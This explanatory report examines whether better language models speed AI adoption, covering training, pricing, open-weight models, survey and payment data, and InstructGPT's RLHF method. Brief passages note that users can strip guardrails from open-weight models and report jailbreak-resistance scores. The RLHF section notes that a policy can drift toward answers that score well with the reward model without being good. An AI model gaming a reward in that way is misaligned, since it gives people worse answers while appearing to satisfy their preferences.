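# How Gains in AI Capability and Instruction-Following Affect the Speed of Adoption

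## Language models as products, and the claim to be examined

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on language models, as do many newer tools for writing, search and programming. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, these products have become much more capable and have spread quickly. Generative AI, the wider class of software that produces text, images or sound, reached nearly 53 per cent of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, according to Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

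Improvements in language models may have caused their spread. A further argument is that if better models win users quickly, developers have a reason to release early, which leaves less time for testing and safeguards. Whether this argument holds depends partly on how companies make, package and charge for language models.

### How developers build a model

A language model contains a neural network, a large web of simple connected processing units. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight or parameter, and the weights together hold what the model has learned. The model takes in and produces text in tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word. During training, software compares the model's predictions with real text and adjusts the weights to shrink the errors. The model learns rules of grammar and facts of geography this way, without anyone writing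 them into it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, describes two main stages of training. The first, pre-training, needs far more computing power. Developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model contains a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably answer questions. Given the line "What is the capital of Peru?", it may continue with "What is the capital of Chile?", because quizzes contain runs of similar questions. GPT-3, the first model that OpenAI sold, behaved much like this. At its launch, OpenAI (2020) said that the model would try to match the pattern of whatever text a customer supplied, and that customers could "program" it by showing it a few examples of the task.

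Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on a smaller set of good answers, then reward it for outputs that meet some standard. For mathematics and code, the standard can be a correct result, which software can check. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it is what people prefer. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, gains in capability since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from bigger models and more data. Post-training can make a model better at solving hard problems and better at doing what an ordinary user asks. A new release often improves both abilities, so finding out which one attracted users requires a case where only one of them improved.

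The extra computation at the time of use goes mainly into reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The same experts give the example of a riddle about something dark that lives high up until someone grinds it, and stays dry until someone drowns it. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and defended the answer line by line. A reasoning model compared how well a pencil, coffee beans and a candle fitted the clues, and chose the coffee bean. A model can also act as an AI agent, which works towards a goal through a series of actions with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser or a command line.

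A language model is only one part of a product. ChatGPT, for example, puts several models, including GPT-5, behind a chat window and adds content filters, web access and links to other applications. OpenAI can therefore change ChatGPT a good deal without training any model.

### How models reach customers

The American developer Anthropic used most of the sales routes when it released a model called Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. According to *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, the company offered the model on a free plan, on paid plans for individuals and organisations, and to software developers, either directly or through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. The free plan included everything except the extended reasoning mode.

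Software developers pay by the token to use a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their programs send it requests. Anthropic charged $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million tokens of output. A reply of 750 words is about 1,000 tokens, so it cost around one and a half cents. Reasoning also counted as output. If the model wrote 10,000 tokens of intermediate steps before the same reply, the cost rose to sixteen and a half cents, eleven times as much.

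Subscribers pay a flat fee, so an extra question costs them nothing until they hit a usage limit. In May 2025, ChatGPT's two main individual plans cost $20 and $200 a month, and at least one feature went to the $200 plan first (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI Codex*). Most people pay nothing, and Stanford HAI describes most generative AI tools as free or nearly free.

The remaining way people get language models is through other companies' software. A few months after the GPT-3 launch, OpenAI licensed the model to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products. When a language model is built into a word processor or a phone, the firm that made the software chooses the model, and the user may not know its name.

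### The main developers, and open-weight models

*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, a data tool from the research group Epoch AI, which tracks the industry, includes five American developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent the rest from cloud providers, including Google, which is also a competitor. As of November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra lead the index of model capability on Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* page.

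Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counted three frontier champions in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China. Alibaba, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) and Baidu released new models in November 2026, according to *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026), a monthly round-up from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. DeepSeek and Moonshot are also well-known Chinese developers.

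Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are closed models, meaning the developer keeps the weights private and sells access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter the model. Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models, but companies in both China and the United States release both kinds. Epoch AI lists Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 as open and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as available only through an API, while OpenAI and Google have each published the weights of smaller models.

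Publishing a model's weights creates safety risks. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out that a developer cannot recall an open-weight model and that users can remove its guardrails. OpenAI gave the risk of misuse as one reason for selling GPT-3 through an API in 2020, since a company that controls access can cut off customers who misuse the model. It also argued that GPT-3 was too large and expensive for most smaller organisations to run themselves.

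Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed closed models by four months on average, a gap similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag in cyber capabilities was longer, at six to seven months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page. A developer with a new capability therefore has perhaps half a year before customers can download something comparable.

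### From GPT-3 to coding agents

OpenAI opened the GPT-3 API in June 2020 as a private beta, and users had to apply for access. Nine months later, tens of thousands of developers were building on it and more than 300 applications used it, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). The model was producing about 4.5 billion words a day. Most people could still use it only through one of those applications.

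OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free chat window. It built ChatGPT from a model in its GPT-3.5 series that had finished training early that year (OpenAI, 2022), so a good part of what was new to the public was how the model was presented.

The first reasoning model, o1-preview, came out in September 2024. This time, capability jumped while access stayed narrow. OpenAI (2024) reported that its reasoning model scored 83 per cent on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematics Olympiad, against 13 per cent for GPT-4o, its existing general model. But o1-preview could not browse the web or accept files, and subscribers could initially send only 30 messages a week. OpenAI expected GPT-4o to be more capable for many common uses in the near term.

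Coding agents followed in 2025. Anthropic released Claude Code in February as a limited preview. It could search code, edit files and run tests from a programmer's terminal, and in Anthropic's early testing it completed some tasks in one pass that would normally take a person 45 minutes or more. In May, OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) announced a rival that ran in the cloud and could work on many tasks in parallel. OpenAI offered it first to business customers and subscribers on the $200 plan, then added it to the $20 plan in June. Epoch AI found that by October 2026, the use of coding agents by OpenAI's own researchers, valued at API prices, was doubling roughly every month. Those researchers build the models and presumably don't pay for their usage, so their habits are a poor guide to how fast an ordinary firm will adopt coding agents.

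### The claim in four links

The claim that better models lead, through adoption, to less safety work has four links:

1. Models improve. Each generation completes harder tasks, or does what users ask more reliably.
2. Improvement speeds adoption. People and organisations take up AI sooner, or use more of it, than they would have done with the older models.
3. Faster adoption rewards whoever releases first, because the early developer collects users and revenue that a later one would have to win back.
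4. That reward draws effort away from safety work, meaning the testing, safeguards and research that aim to prevent harm, including harm to people who never use the product.

The *International AI Safety Report* accepts something close to the last step in this chain, saying that the pace of development "can create pressure to prioritise speed over risk management". The statement leaves open how often this happens and how much of the pressure comes from competition for users.

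Any one link can fail even if the others hold. Test results seem to support link 1, but the same experts warn that a model's results before release do not reliably predict how useful it will be in practice, so a model with a higher score may be no more useful to someone who wants a letter drafted.

ChatGPT's history offers evidence both for and against link 3. It had most of the market for three and a half years, which is a large advantage, but one that rivals could erode. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reported that ChatGPT still had over a billion monthly users in June 2026, but that consumers were increasingly choosing Google's Gemini.

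In 2020 OpenAI offered a direct counter-argument to link 4 when it said that selling access to GPT-3 would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. This is the company's account of its own motives, and it includes no figure for how much of the money went to safety. The same technical advance may also improve both capability and safety. On one of OpenAI's hardest tests of whether users could trick a model into breaking its safety rules, o1-preview scored 84 out of 100 and GPT-4o scored 22. OpenAI attributed the gain to the new model's ability to reason about the rules. Resistance to such tricks is only one part of safety, but here it improved along with capability.

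Disproving one link also does not disprove the others. If low prices drove adoption, link 2 would be wrong, but a developer might still profit from releasing first and might still cut its testing to do so. And safety work could shrink under pressure from investors or governments even if users did not care who released first.

Link 2 is the easiest to take for granted. Suppose a woman has heard of chatbots but has never installed one. Then a phone update adds an assistant button beside her keyboard. She uses it to shorten a message to her landlord, likes the result, and starts using it most days. The model behind the button is a year old. A pollster would count her as a new user, and anyone plotting adoption against model quality would attribute her adoption to whatever model came out that month, although no improvement had reached her.

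A price cut can have the same effect. If the price per token falls by 20 per cent and the model stays the same, a small firm that spends $100 a month sorting customer emails through an API can sort a quarter more of them for the same money. In practice, prices seldom fall without the model also changing. OpenAI cut token prices by 20 per cent with GPT-6.2 Astra, Xinhua reported, but the new model was also markedly better at complex professional tasks.

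An improved model can also be cheaper to use. In tests that Xinhua cites, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max used 35 per cent fewer tokens than its predecessor in its high-intensity reasoning mode, and the average cost of a task fell by about 60 per cent. The drop in tokens explains only part of that saving, so the average cost per token must also have fallen, by close to 40 per cent. If a firm doubled its use of such a model, no one could tell from its bills alone whether it did so because the answers were better or because they were cheaper.

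## What counts as adoption, and who has adopted

A firm can double its use of AI without adding to the number of firms that use it. Both changes go by the name of adoption, and better models could cause one of them while having little effect on the other. Researchers count four different things:

- Reach is the share of a population that uses AI at all within a stated period.
- Intensity is how much each user uses AI, in hours, messages or tokens.
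- Depth is how far an organisation's work depends on AI, as opposed to occasional use.
- Spending is how much people and organisations pay for AI.

Many American workers use generative AI, but for a small share of their working time. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of employed Americans surveyed in January and February 2026 used it for work, and that AI use took up 5.2 per cent of all the hours Americans worked. If users work about as long as everyone else, that is roughly 12 per cent of a user's hours, or five hours in a 40-hour week. Senior executives used AI less, averaging 1.5 hours a week, according to *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026).

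Adoption within firms is also limited. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used a special Census Bureau questionnaire to find out where American firms used AI across 15 business functions, such as marketing, finance and customer service. Among firms that used AI, 57 per cent did so in three functions or fewer, most often in sales and marketing. Two-thirds used it to help people with their tasks, and only 2 per cent reported cutting jobs because of it.

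Workers who do the same job often differ in whether they use AI. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) showed each respondent the ten most important tasks in their occupation, then asked which ones they did and which ones AI helped with. More than 20 per cent of workers used AI in four out of five occupations, but only one occupation in six passed 70 per cent, and no single task did. These workers can all get the same models, so something besides model quality must explain why some use AI and others don't. AI companies' chat records can't show this pattern because they leave out people who never log in.

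Spending on AI is far more uneven than its use. Ramp, which handles card and bill payments for businesses, tracks what its customers pay for AI. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that the median firm spent $16.32 per employee in October 2026, while the median firm in the top 1 per cent spent $10,200. In Ramp's data, 1 per cent of businesses account for 80 per cent of the revenue going to OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer that releases early to gain revenue is therefore competing mostly for a small group of customers who add little to a count of users.

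When prices are changing, spending is also a poor measure of how heavily people use AI. The average price of a million tokens fell 21 per cent in the month before Kharazian's update.

### Surveys of people

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have asked Americans aged 18 to 64 about generative AI every quarter since August 2024, through their online Real-Time Population Survey. Employed people answer separate questions about using it for their job and outside it, and count as users if they say yes to either. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* shows that adoption rose from 44.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. Personal use is more common than use for work. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work* shows that 54.8 per cent used AI outside work in the second quarter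 of 2026, up from 45.9 per cent a year earlier.

Reach rose by about two and a half percentage points a quarter over this period. Each round has about 5,000 respondents, so sampling error alone can move the measured change between two quarters by about two points in either direction. The series can therefore show a trend over a year or more, but not whether one model launch brought in users.

Figures from different releases of the series also don't match. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024), the first report, gave 39 per cent for August 2024, but the current series gives 44.6 per cent for the same quarter. Subtracting the old figure from the latest figure in the current series therefore overstates growth by more than five points.

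*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the nonpartisan Pew Research Center, found lower use. Of the 5,119 adults it surveyed in February 2026, 49 per cent said they used chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, compared with 57.9 per cent in the Real-Time Population Survey for the same quarter. Most of the difference comes from age. Pew includes people aged 65 and over, who make up a little under a quarter of American adults, and only 23 per cent of them use chatbots. Without them, Pew's figure would be about 57 per cent.

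Pew's previous figure, 33 per cent, dates from the summer of 2024, so the rise to 49 per cent took about a year and a half. Pew also changed the question, having previously asked only people who had heard of chatbots whether they had "ever used" one. The old wording would count someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up, which the new wording might not, so the share of people who currently use chatbots may have grown by somewhat more than 16 points.

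In February 2026, half of the 23,717 US employees polled by Gallup said they used AI at work, up from 21 per cent in mid-2023, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026). Only 13 per cent used it daily, and 22 per cent used it less often than a few times a week. Stockton's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* reports that 21 per cent of respondents in the same poll said AI was transforming how work gets done at their workplace.

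Some surveys disagree with these. The research firm SSRS reported in *AI Usage in America* (2026) that 65 per cent of adults had used an AI platform in the past week. That is well above Pew's figure from three months earlier, even though Pew set no time limit. SSRS reports on seven platforms by name, and a list of names may remind people of tools they would otherwise forget. Surveys of AI use at work differ even on the direction of change. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* compares three of them. The surveys by Gallup and Bick's group show continued growth towards 50 per cent, while the one by Hartley and colleagues shows a fall.

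All of these surveys miss people who use AI without knowing it or without thinking of it as AI. Six in ten American adults told Pew that they read the AI summaries above search results. If reading a summary counts as use, the share of adults who use AI in Pew's data rises from 49 per cent to at least 60.

### Surveys and payment records of firms

The main official source on American firms' use of AI is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. It covers almost every non-farm business with at least one employee. Its sample contains about 1.2 million businesses in six groups, and each business answers once every 12 weeks, according to slides published by the National Academies. In September 2023, when the Bureau first asked about AI, 3.7 per cent of firms had used it in the previous two weeks. By late 2025 about 10 per cent had, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026).

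Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". Since then it has asked about "any of its business functions". The new wording raised the reported rate from about 10 per cent to 17.3 per cent. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows a further rise to 24.6 per cent in early October 2026, which came from more firms using AI.

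A second change followed in October 2026, when an executive order led the Bureau to ask firms whether they "use Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that it was formerly called AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, quotes both versions and wonders whether the new term will confuse businesses. The first two readings after the change were 24.2 and 25.0 per cent, so the new term seems to have made little difference overall.

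Ramp counts a business as an adopter if it pays for an AI product during the month. In October 2026, 56.8 per cent of Ramp's customers did so, up from 55.8 per cent in September by Kharazian's figures. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) described the September figure as more than half of "all businesses", but Ramp's index covers only its own customers.

Surveys of managers give the highest adoption figures. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, and found that 69 per cent of the firms used AI. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that the consultancy McKinsey put the figure at nearly nine in ten in mid-2026. But more than a third of McKinsey's respondents worked for organisations with revenue above a billion dollars.

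| Source | Who is in the sample | What counts as use | Period | Latest reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bick and colleagues | Americans aged 18 to 64 | Generative AI for any purpose | April to June 2026 | 61.8% |
| Gottfried and colleagues (Pew) | US adults | Any use of chatbots | February 2026 | 49% |
| Tech Newsday (Gallup) | US employees | AI at work | February 2026 | 50% |
| Kent Applied (Census Bureau) | US businesses with employees | Any business function, past two weeks | To 1 November 2026 | 25.0% |
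| Kharazian (Ramp) | Ramp's US customers | Payment for AI during the month | October 2026 | 56.8% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in four countries, through executives | Current use of AI technologies | November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% |

### How 25 and 57 per cent can both describe American firms

Ramp counts businesses that pay for AI, while the Census Bureau counts those that have used it recently. If a partner in a 12-person architecture practice pays $20 a month for ChatGPT but last opened it three weeks ago, only Ramp would count the practice as an adopter. If a shop manager writes every advertisement with a free chatbot, only the Census Bureau would count the shop.

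The largest difference is probably in which firms each source covers. Most American businesses are very small, and the Census figure counts each firm once, regardless of size. Bonney and colleagues found that 18 per cent of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, but that those firms employed 32 per cent of workers. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50 to 60 per cent used it. The Census Bureau's question can therefore produce a figure like Ramp's when it is put to large firms in these sectors. Epoch AI noted in *After the ChatGPT Moment*, an analysis of how fast AI had spread by 2025, that Ramp's customers lean towards technology and finance.

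Free use cannot explain why Ramp's figure is higher than the Census Bureau's. That figure leaves out free chatbots and AI features inside other software, so including them would raise it and widen the gap.

The time window helps explain the difference between subscription data and Census responses. A firm with a monthly subscription counts as an adopter every month, even if nobody logs in. A Census respondent has to recall actual use in the past two weeks and may not know whether staff used AI. Bonney and colleagues found that workers used AI in 23 per cent of firms, while 18 per cent of firms used it in a business function.

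Even the Census Bureau's new, broader question probably misses some AI use. Europe's official survey lists eight specific AI technologies and goes to the person in charge of information technology. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick and colleagues estimated that 34 per cent of American firms would have counted as users in early 2025 if they had answered a similar survey. The Bureau found half that share with its new question at the end of that year. The European survey leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, but the gap remained when Bick and colleagues excluded those firms from the American data too.

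The executive survey, by contrast, seems to overstate adoption. It put adoption among American firms at 78 per cent when weighted by employment, or 69 per cent when every firm counts equally. About 30 per cent of the firms in its American sample have at least 100 employees, compared with roughly 2 per cent of all American firms. The executives also answer questions about their own use of AI just before the questions about their firm, so some may confuse their own use with the firm's.

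Adoption levels depend heavily on how they are measured, so changes within each series are better evidence on whether improved models speed up adoption. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* found no growth in November 2025, when its index stood at 45 per cent. Ramp attributed this to the fading effect of the latest advances, after adoption had climbed earlier in 2025 alongside a large improvement in model capability. The Census figure was also nearly flat from mid-November to the end of December. Both series then rose through 2026 as new models came out.

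This fits the idea that better models lead more firms to adopt AI, but the only evidence is the timing. Ramp also changed its method during 2026. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* introduced a newer index that tracks vendors differently and puts more weight on spending per employee, so some of the 12-point rise since November 2025 may come from better counting.

Firms have also been good at predicting their own adoption. At the start of 2025, about 9 per cent planned to use AI within six months, and the actual rate at the end of June was in line with that, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). In the winter of 2025–26, 22 per cent of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and the Census figure for late June was 21.7 per cent. If new models often led firms with no plans to use AI to adopt it, these forecasts should have been too low. But firms may have expected the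 models to improve and planned for it.

### The comparison with the PC and the internet

Generative AI reached 53 per cent of the population faster than the personal computer or the internet did, according to Stanford HAI. The comparison goes back to a 2024 paper by Bick, Blandin and Deming, who measured each technology's adoption from the launch of its first mass-market product. Their survey question about work copies one that the US government asked about computers between 1984 and 2003, so the answers are about as comparable as answers from different decades can be.

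ChatGPT has also spread faster than the long-run trend in technology adoption would predict, according to Epoch AI's data. Electricity took about four decades to reach 70 per cent of American households, and the telephone took about six. Newer technologies have generally spread faster. Epoch AI extended that trend to 2022 and found that a typical new technology would take about eight years to reach 10 per cent of people and ten and a half years to reach 30 per cent. It estimates that 10 per cent of Americans were using ChatGPT weekly just under two years after its release, and 30 per cent about six months later.

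Much of this speed reflects easy access. A family that wanted a computer in the 1980s had to buy an expensive machine and find a place for it. ChatGPT was free in 2022, and people could try it on a phone or laptop that most of them already had. A fairer comparison is with other free apps. Epoch AI found that ChatGPT reached 100 million users faster than almost any product before or since, and named the game Pokémon Go and Meta's social network Threads as the likeliest exceptions. The spread of Threads is better explained by easy access than by a leap in what social networks can do, since Instagram users could join with the accounts they already had.

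Measurements of generative AI adoption usually start with ChatGPT's release. Starting with GPT-3 instead adds only about two years, and Epoch AI found that the spread would still be faster than the historical trend. However, its data mix people with households, since a household counted as having a telephone if anyone in it could use one.

Loose definitions of use are a bigger problem. Households that bought a refrigerator used it every day, but the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that about a quarter of generative AI users use it daily. Epoch AI estimated that about 7 per cent of Americans used ChatGPT on a given day in March 2025, when surveys put the share who used generative AI at all near 50 per cent.

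Stanford HAI's figures also show how much the measure matters. The report that gives 53 per cent for the population ranks the United States 24th among countries, at 28.3 per cent, but the Real-Time Population Survey put use in the United States at 54.5 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. The country ranking must be based on a much stricter measure of use, or on very different data. In that ranking, Singapore is at 61 per cent and the United Arab Emirates at 54 per cent, and use tends to rise with national income.

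### Who uses AI

Among individuals, chatbot use varies most by age. In Pew's survey, 66 per cent of Americans under 30 used chatbots and 61 per cent of those aged 30 to 49, but only 42 per cent of those aged 50 to 64 and 23 per cent of those aged 65 and over. Use was also higher in the upper income tier (66 per cent) than in the lower tier (41 per cent). The basic versions are free, so price alone is unlikely to explain the income gap. At work, the main difference is education. Across the seven countries in *Mind the Gap*, university graduates were 25 percentage points more likely than other workers to use AI for their jobs.

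Men and women now use chatbots at nearly the same rate, 50 and 47 per cent in Pew's data. But 27 per cent of men use them every day, compared with 20 per cent of women.

Adoption generally rises with firm size. Willison averaged the six Census readings up to early October 2026 and got 40.7 per cent for firms with at least 250 employees and 27.9 per cent for those with 50 to 99. Firms with one to four employees averaged 23.3 per cent, slightly more than those with five to 19. Adoption also varies by industry. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 39.7 per cent of firms in the information sector used AI in the spring of 2026, compared with about 14 per cent of retailers.

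### The gap between the United States and Europe

*Mind the Gap* surveyed workers in the United States and six European countries, using the same questions. In early 2026, 43 per cent of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 32 per cent of Europeans. Of the six European countries, Britain had the highest rate, at 36 per cent, and Italy the lowest, at 26 per cent. Americans who used AI also spent more time using it than European users did. The share of all working hours that involved AI was about twice as high in the United States as in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands, and more than three times as high as in Germany, France and Italy.

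Differences in the models or their prices can hardly explain this. A ChatGPT Plus subscription costs $20 a month in the United States and about €20 plus tax in Europe, and people in all seven countries can use the basic versions of ChatGPT and Gemini for free.

Bick and colleagues instead tested how much of the gap comes from the kinds of workers and firms each country has. They used a standard method called an Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which splits the gap into two parts:

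gap = (X_c − X_US) × β_US + remainder

X_c describes the make-up of country c's workforce, such as the shares of graduates or of people in large firms, and X_US does the same for the United States. β_US measures how strongly each characteristic is associated with AI use among Americans. The first part is therefore the gap that would exist if each type of worker in country c used AI as much as the same type does in the United States.

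In an invented example, half of all workers in the United States have office jobs, and 60 per cent of office workers and 20 per cent of everyone else use AI, so reach is 40 per cent. In another country, only 40 per cent of workers have office jobs, and reach is 30 per cent. At American rates of use for each group, its reach would be 36 per cent (0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 20). The smaller share of office jobs therefore explains four points of the ten-point gap and leaves six unexplained.

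In the real data, the gap averaged 10.9 points, and differences in workforce make-up explained 6.1 points, or 55 per cent. Occupation, industry and firm size accounted for two-thirds of the explained part, and age, sex and education for the rest. Results varied a good deal between countries. Make-up explained Sweden's whole gap, but Britain's adoption rate would have been even lower with an American workforce.

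When the researchers also included whether employers encouraged their workers to use AI, the method accounted for nearly all of the gap. AI use was also higher where employers provided AI tools, but training was not associated with higher use. Firms that rewarded good performance and dealt with poor performance also had higher use.

These results don't prove that encouragement causes adoption. Managers may encourage AI use because their staff already use it, and workers who use AI every day are more likely to notice the encouragement. But the large and persistent gap between countries with the same models at similar prices shows that model quality isn't the only thing that determines how fast AI spreads.

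### Whether better models have changed these gaps

Some gaps have narrowed as models have improved. In 2024 men were 11 percentage points more likely than women to say that they used chatbots, but by February 2026 that gap had closed. People in their thirties and forties also caught up with those under 30. Models that need less careful prompting might well have this effect, because they are easier to use for people with less experience of new technology. But the share of adults who had heard at least a little about chatbots also rose, from about seven in ten in August 2024 to about nine in ten in February 2026, and this may explain some of the narrowing.

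Other gaps have grown. Between the two rounds of *Mind the Gap*, in mid-2025 and early 2026, use at work rose by 3.6 percentage points in the United States but by no more than 1.1 points in Germany, France and Italy. Bick, Blandin and Deming report in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* that use for work among American managers rose from 49.6 to 71.9 per cent in the year to the second quarter of 2026. The share of all working-age adults using generative AI rose by only ten points in the same period. The sample of 5,000 includes few managers, so the size of their increase is uncertain, but the figure rose every quarter.

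Whether a gap has grown can also depend on whether it is measured in absolute or relative terms. The standard deviation of European countries' firm adoption rates, which measures how far they typically lie from the average, doubled from 4.9 percentage points in 2021 to 10.0 in 2025. Average adoption in the EU rose faster, from 8 to 20 per cent, so the gaps grew in percentage points but shrank relative to the average. Earlier in 2026, the top 1 per cent of Ramp's customers spent $7,450 per employee a month, about 650 times the median firm's $11.38. By October the difference in dollars was much larger, but the ratio had fallen to about 625.

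Better models could either narrow or widen the gaps between users. Beginners benefit when models follow ordinary requests more reliably, because they get a good answer on the first try. But gains on harder tasks go first to people who have such tasks to do and an employer who pays for the best version. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick and colleagues found that experienced users use AI for more of their tasks, which suggests that an early lead can grow even if the models don't change.

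None of these series can separate the two effects. A new model usually becomes available to men and women, or to Americans and Germans, at about the same time, so there is no comparison group without it. In addition, surveys like Pew's record which brand people use but not which model. A retired teacher on the free version of ChatGPT and a programmer on the $200 plan give the same answer, although their models may differ greatly in capability.

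## Capability, instruction-following and access

A new AI product may win users because it improves on earlier ones in capability, instruction-following or access. Capability is the range and difficulty of tasks a model can complete when given the best possible prompt. Instruction-following is how reliably the model does what an ordinary user asks, without special prompting. Access covers the model's price, interface and distribution.

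GPT-3 was a capable model that often failed to follow instructions. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave the example of asking it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 might explain theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because a base model continues a text instead of answering it. InstructGPT, a version OpenAI had trained further, answered in one simple sentence about people who went to the moon and sent back pictures. GPT-3 could do many tasks of this kind, but users had to word the prompt carefully.

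A model trained to follow instructions can also lack the ability to do the task. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested whether models could remove offensive words from a sentence using written feedback. An InstructGPT model with about 1.3 billion parameters lacked the ability and succeeded only 2.5 per cent of the time, while the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT succeeded 35.6 per cent of the time. GPT-3 of the same larger size, without instruction training, scored 38.5 per cent, so the training had not helped.

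InstructGPT also shows that a developer interface can limit a good model's reach. OpenAI put a first version on its API in January 2021 and made the InstructGPT models the default there a year later, according to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). Customers could type prompts into a web page called the Playground, but few people outside software development ever saw the improvement.

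### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) detail the three steps of OpenAI's RLHF process in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors and took most of the prompts from customers who had used earlier versions of the model in the Playground. Nearly half of these prompts were requests to write something new, such as a story. Fewer than a fifth were requests to classify a text or answer a question, the tasks that academic tests mostly cover.

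The contractors first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to predict these answers, just as it had earlier learned to predict web text. Researchers call this supervised fine-tuning.

Next, the contractors ranked answers that models had written. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor saw between four and nine answers and put them in order. A ranking of four answers gives six pairs to compare, and a ranking of nine gives 36. The researchers used these pairs to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. If r(x, y) is the score for answer y to prompt x, y_w is the answer the contractor preferred and y_l is the other one, the training minimises the average over all pairs of

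loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person would prefer the first answer. Equal scores give 50 per cent. If the preferred answer scores two points higher, the probability is 88 per cent and the loss is 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13, and training changes the reward model's weights much more.

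In the last step, the model from the first step practised on about 31,000 prompts without any human in the loop. It wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusted the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity it maximised was, in its simplest form,

r(x, y) − β log(π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x))

Here π_RL is the probability that the model in training assigns to the answer, and π_SFT is the probability that the supervised model assigns to it. The second term penalises drift from the supervised model. If the model in training becomes ten times as likely as the supervised model to give some answer, the penalty is 2.3β. The reward model only approximates what people like, so without the penalty, training can favour answers that score well but aren't good.

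This procedure made the model worse at some tasks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues reversed most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the last step. The loss mattered in practice because customers might not adopt a more obedient model if it was less capable.

### A small tuned model against a large untuned one

Contractors who rated the models' answers preferred those of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. They did so even when the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt with examples to help it follow instructions. When the two models were the same size, the contractors chose InstructGPT over GPT-3 without the prompt 85 per cent of the time, and over GPT-3 with the prompt 71 per cent of the time.

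The special prompt therefore recovered part of the difference without any training. Two of the researchers found it by holding a competition in which each spent an hour trying prompts on GPT-3. An ordinary customer was unlikely to do the same, and much of InstructGPT's benefit was that customers didn't have to search for such a prompt.

The training also took little computation. The reinforcement learning run for the largest model used 60 petaflop/s-days, 1.6 per cent of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. A petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a whole day. OpenAI argued that so little training could teach the model few new abilities, and that it mainly "unlocks" those GPT-3 already had.

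A model can become much more useful while its capability stays about the same. For the tasks customers were requesting in 2021, such as short pieces of writing and lists of ideas, raters preferred a small model tuned to follow instructions over a large untuned one that often didn't follow them. A smaller model also costs much less to run. But whether following instructions makes up for smaller size depends on the task. When the task was to remove offensive words, the large untuned model beat the small tuned one by about fifteen to one.

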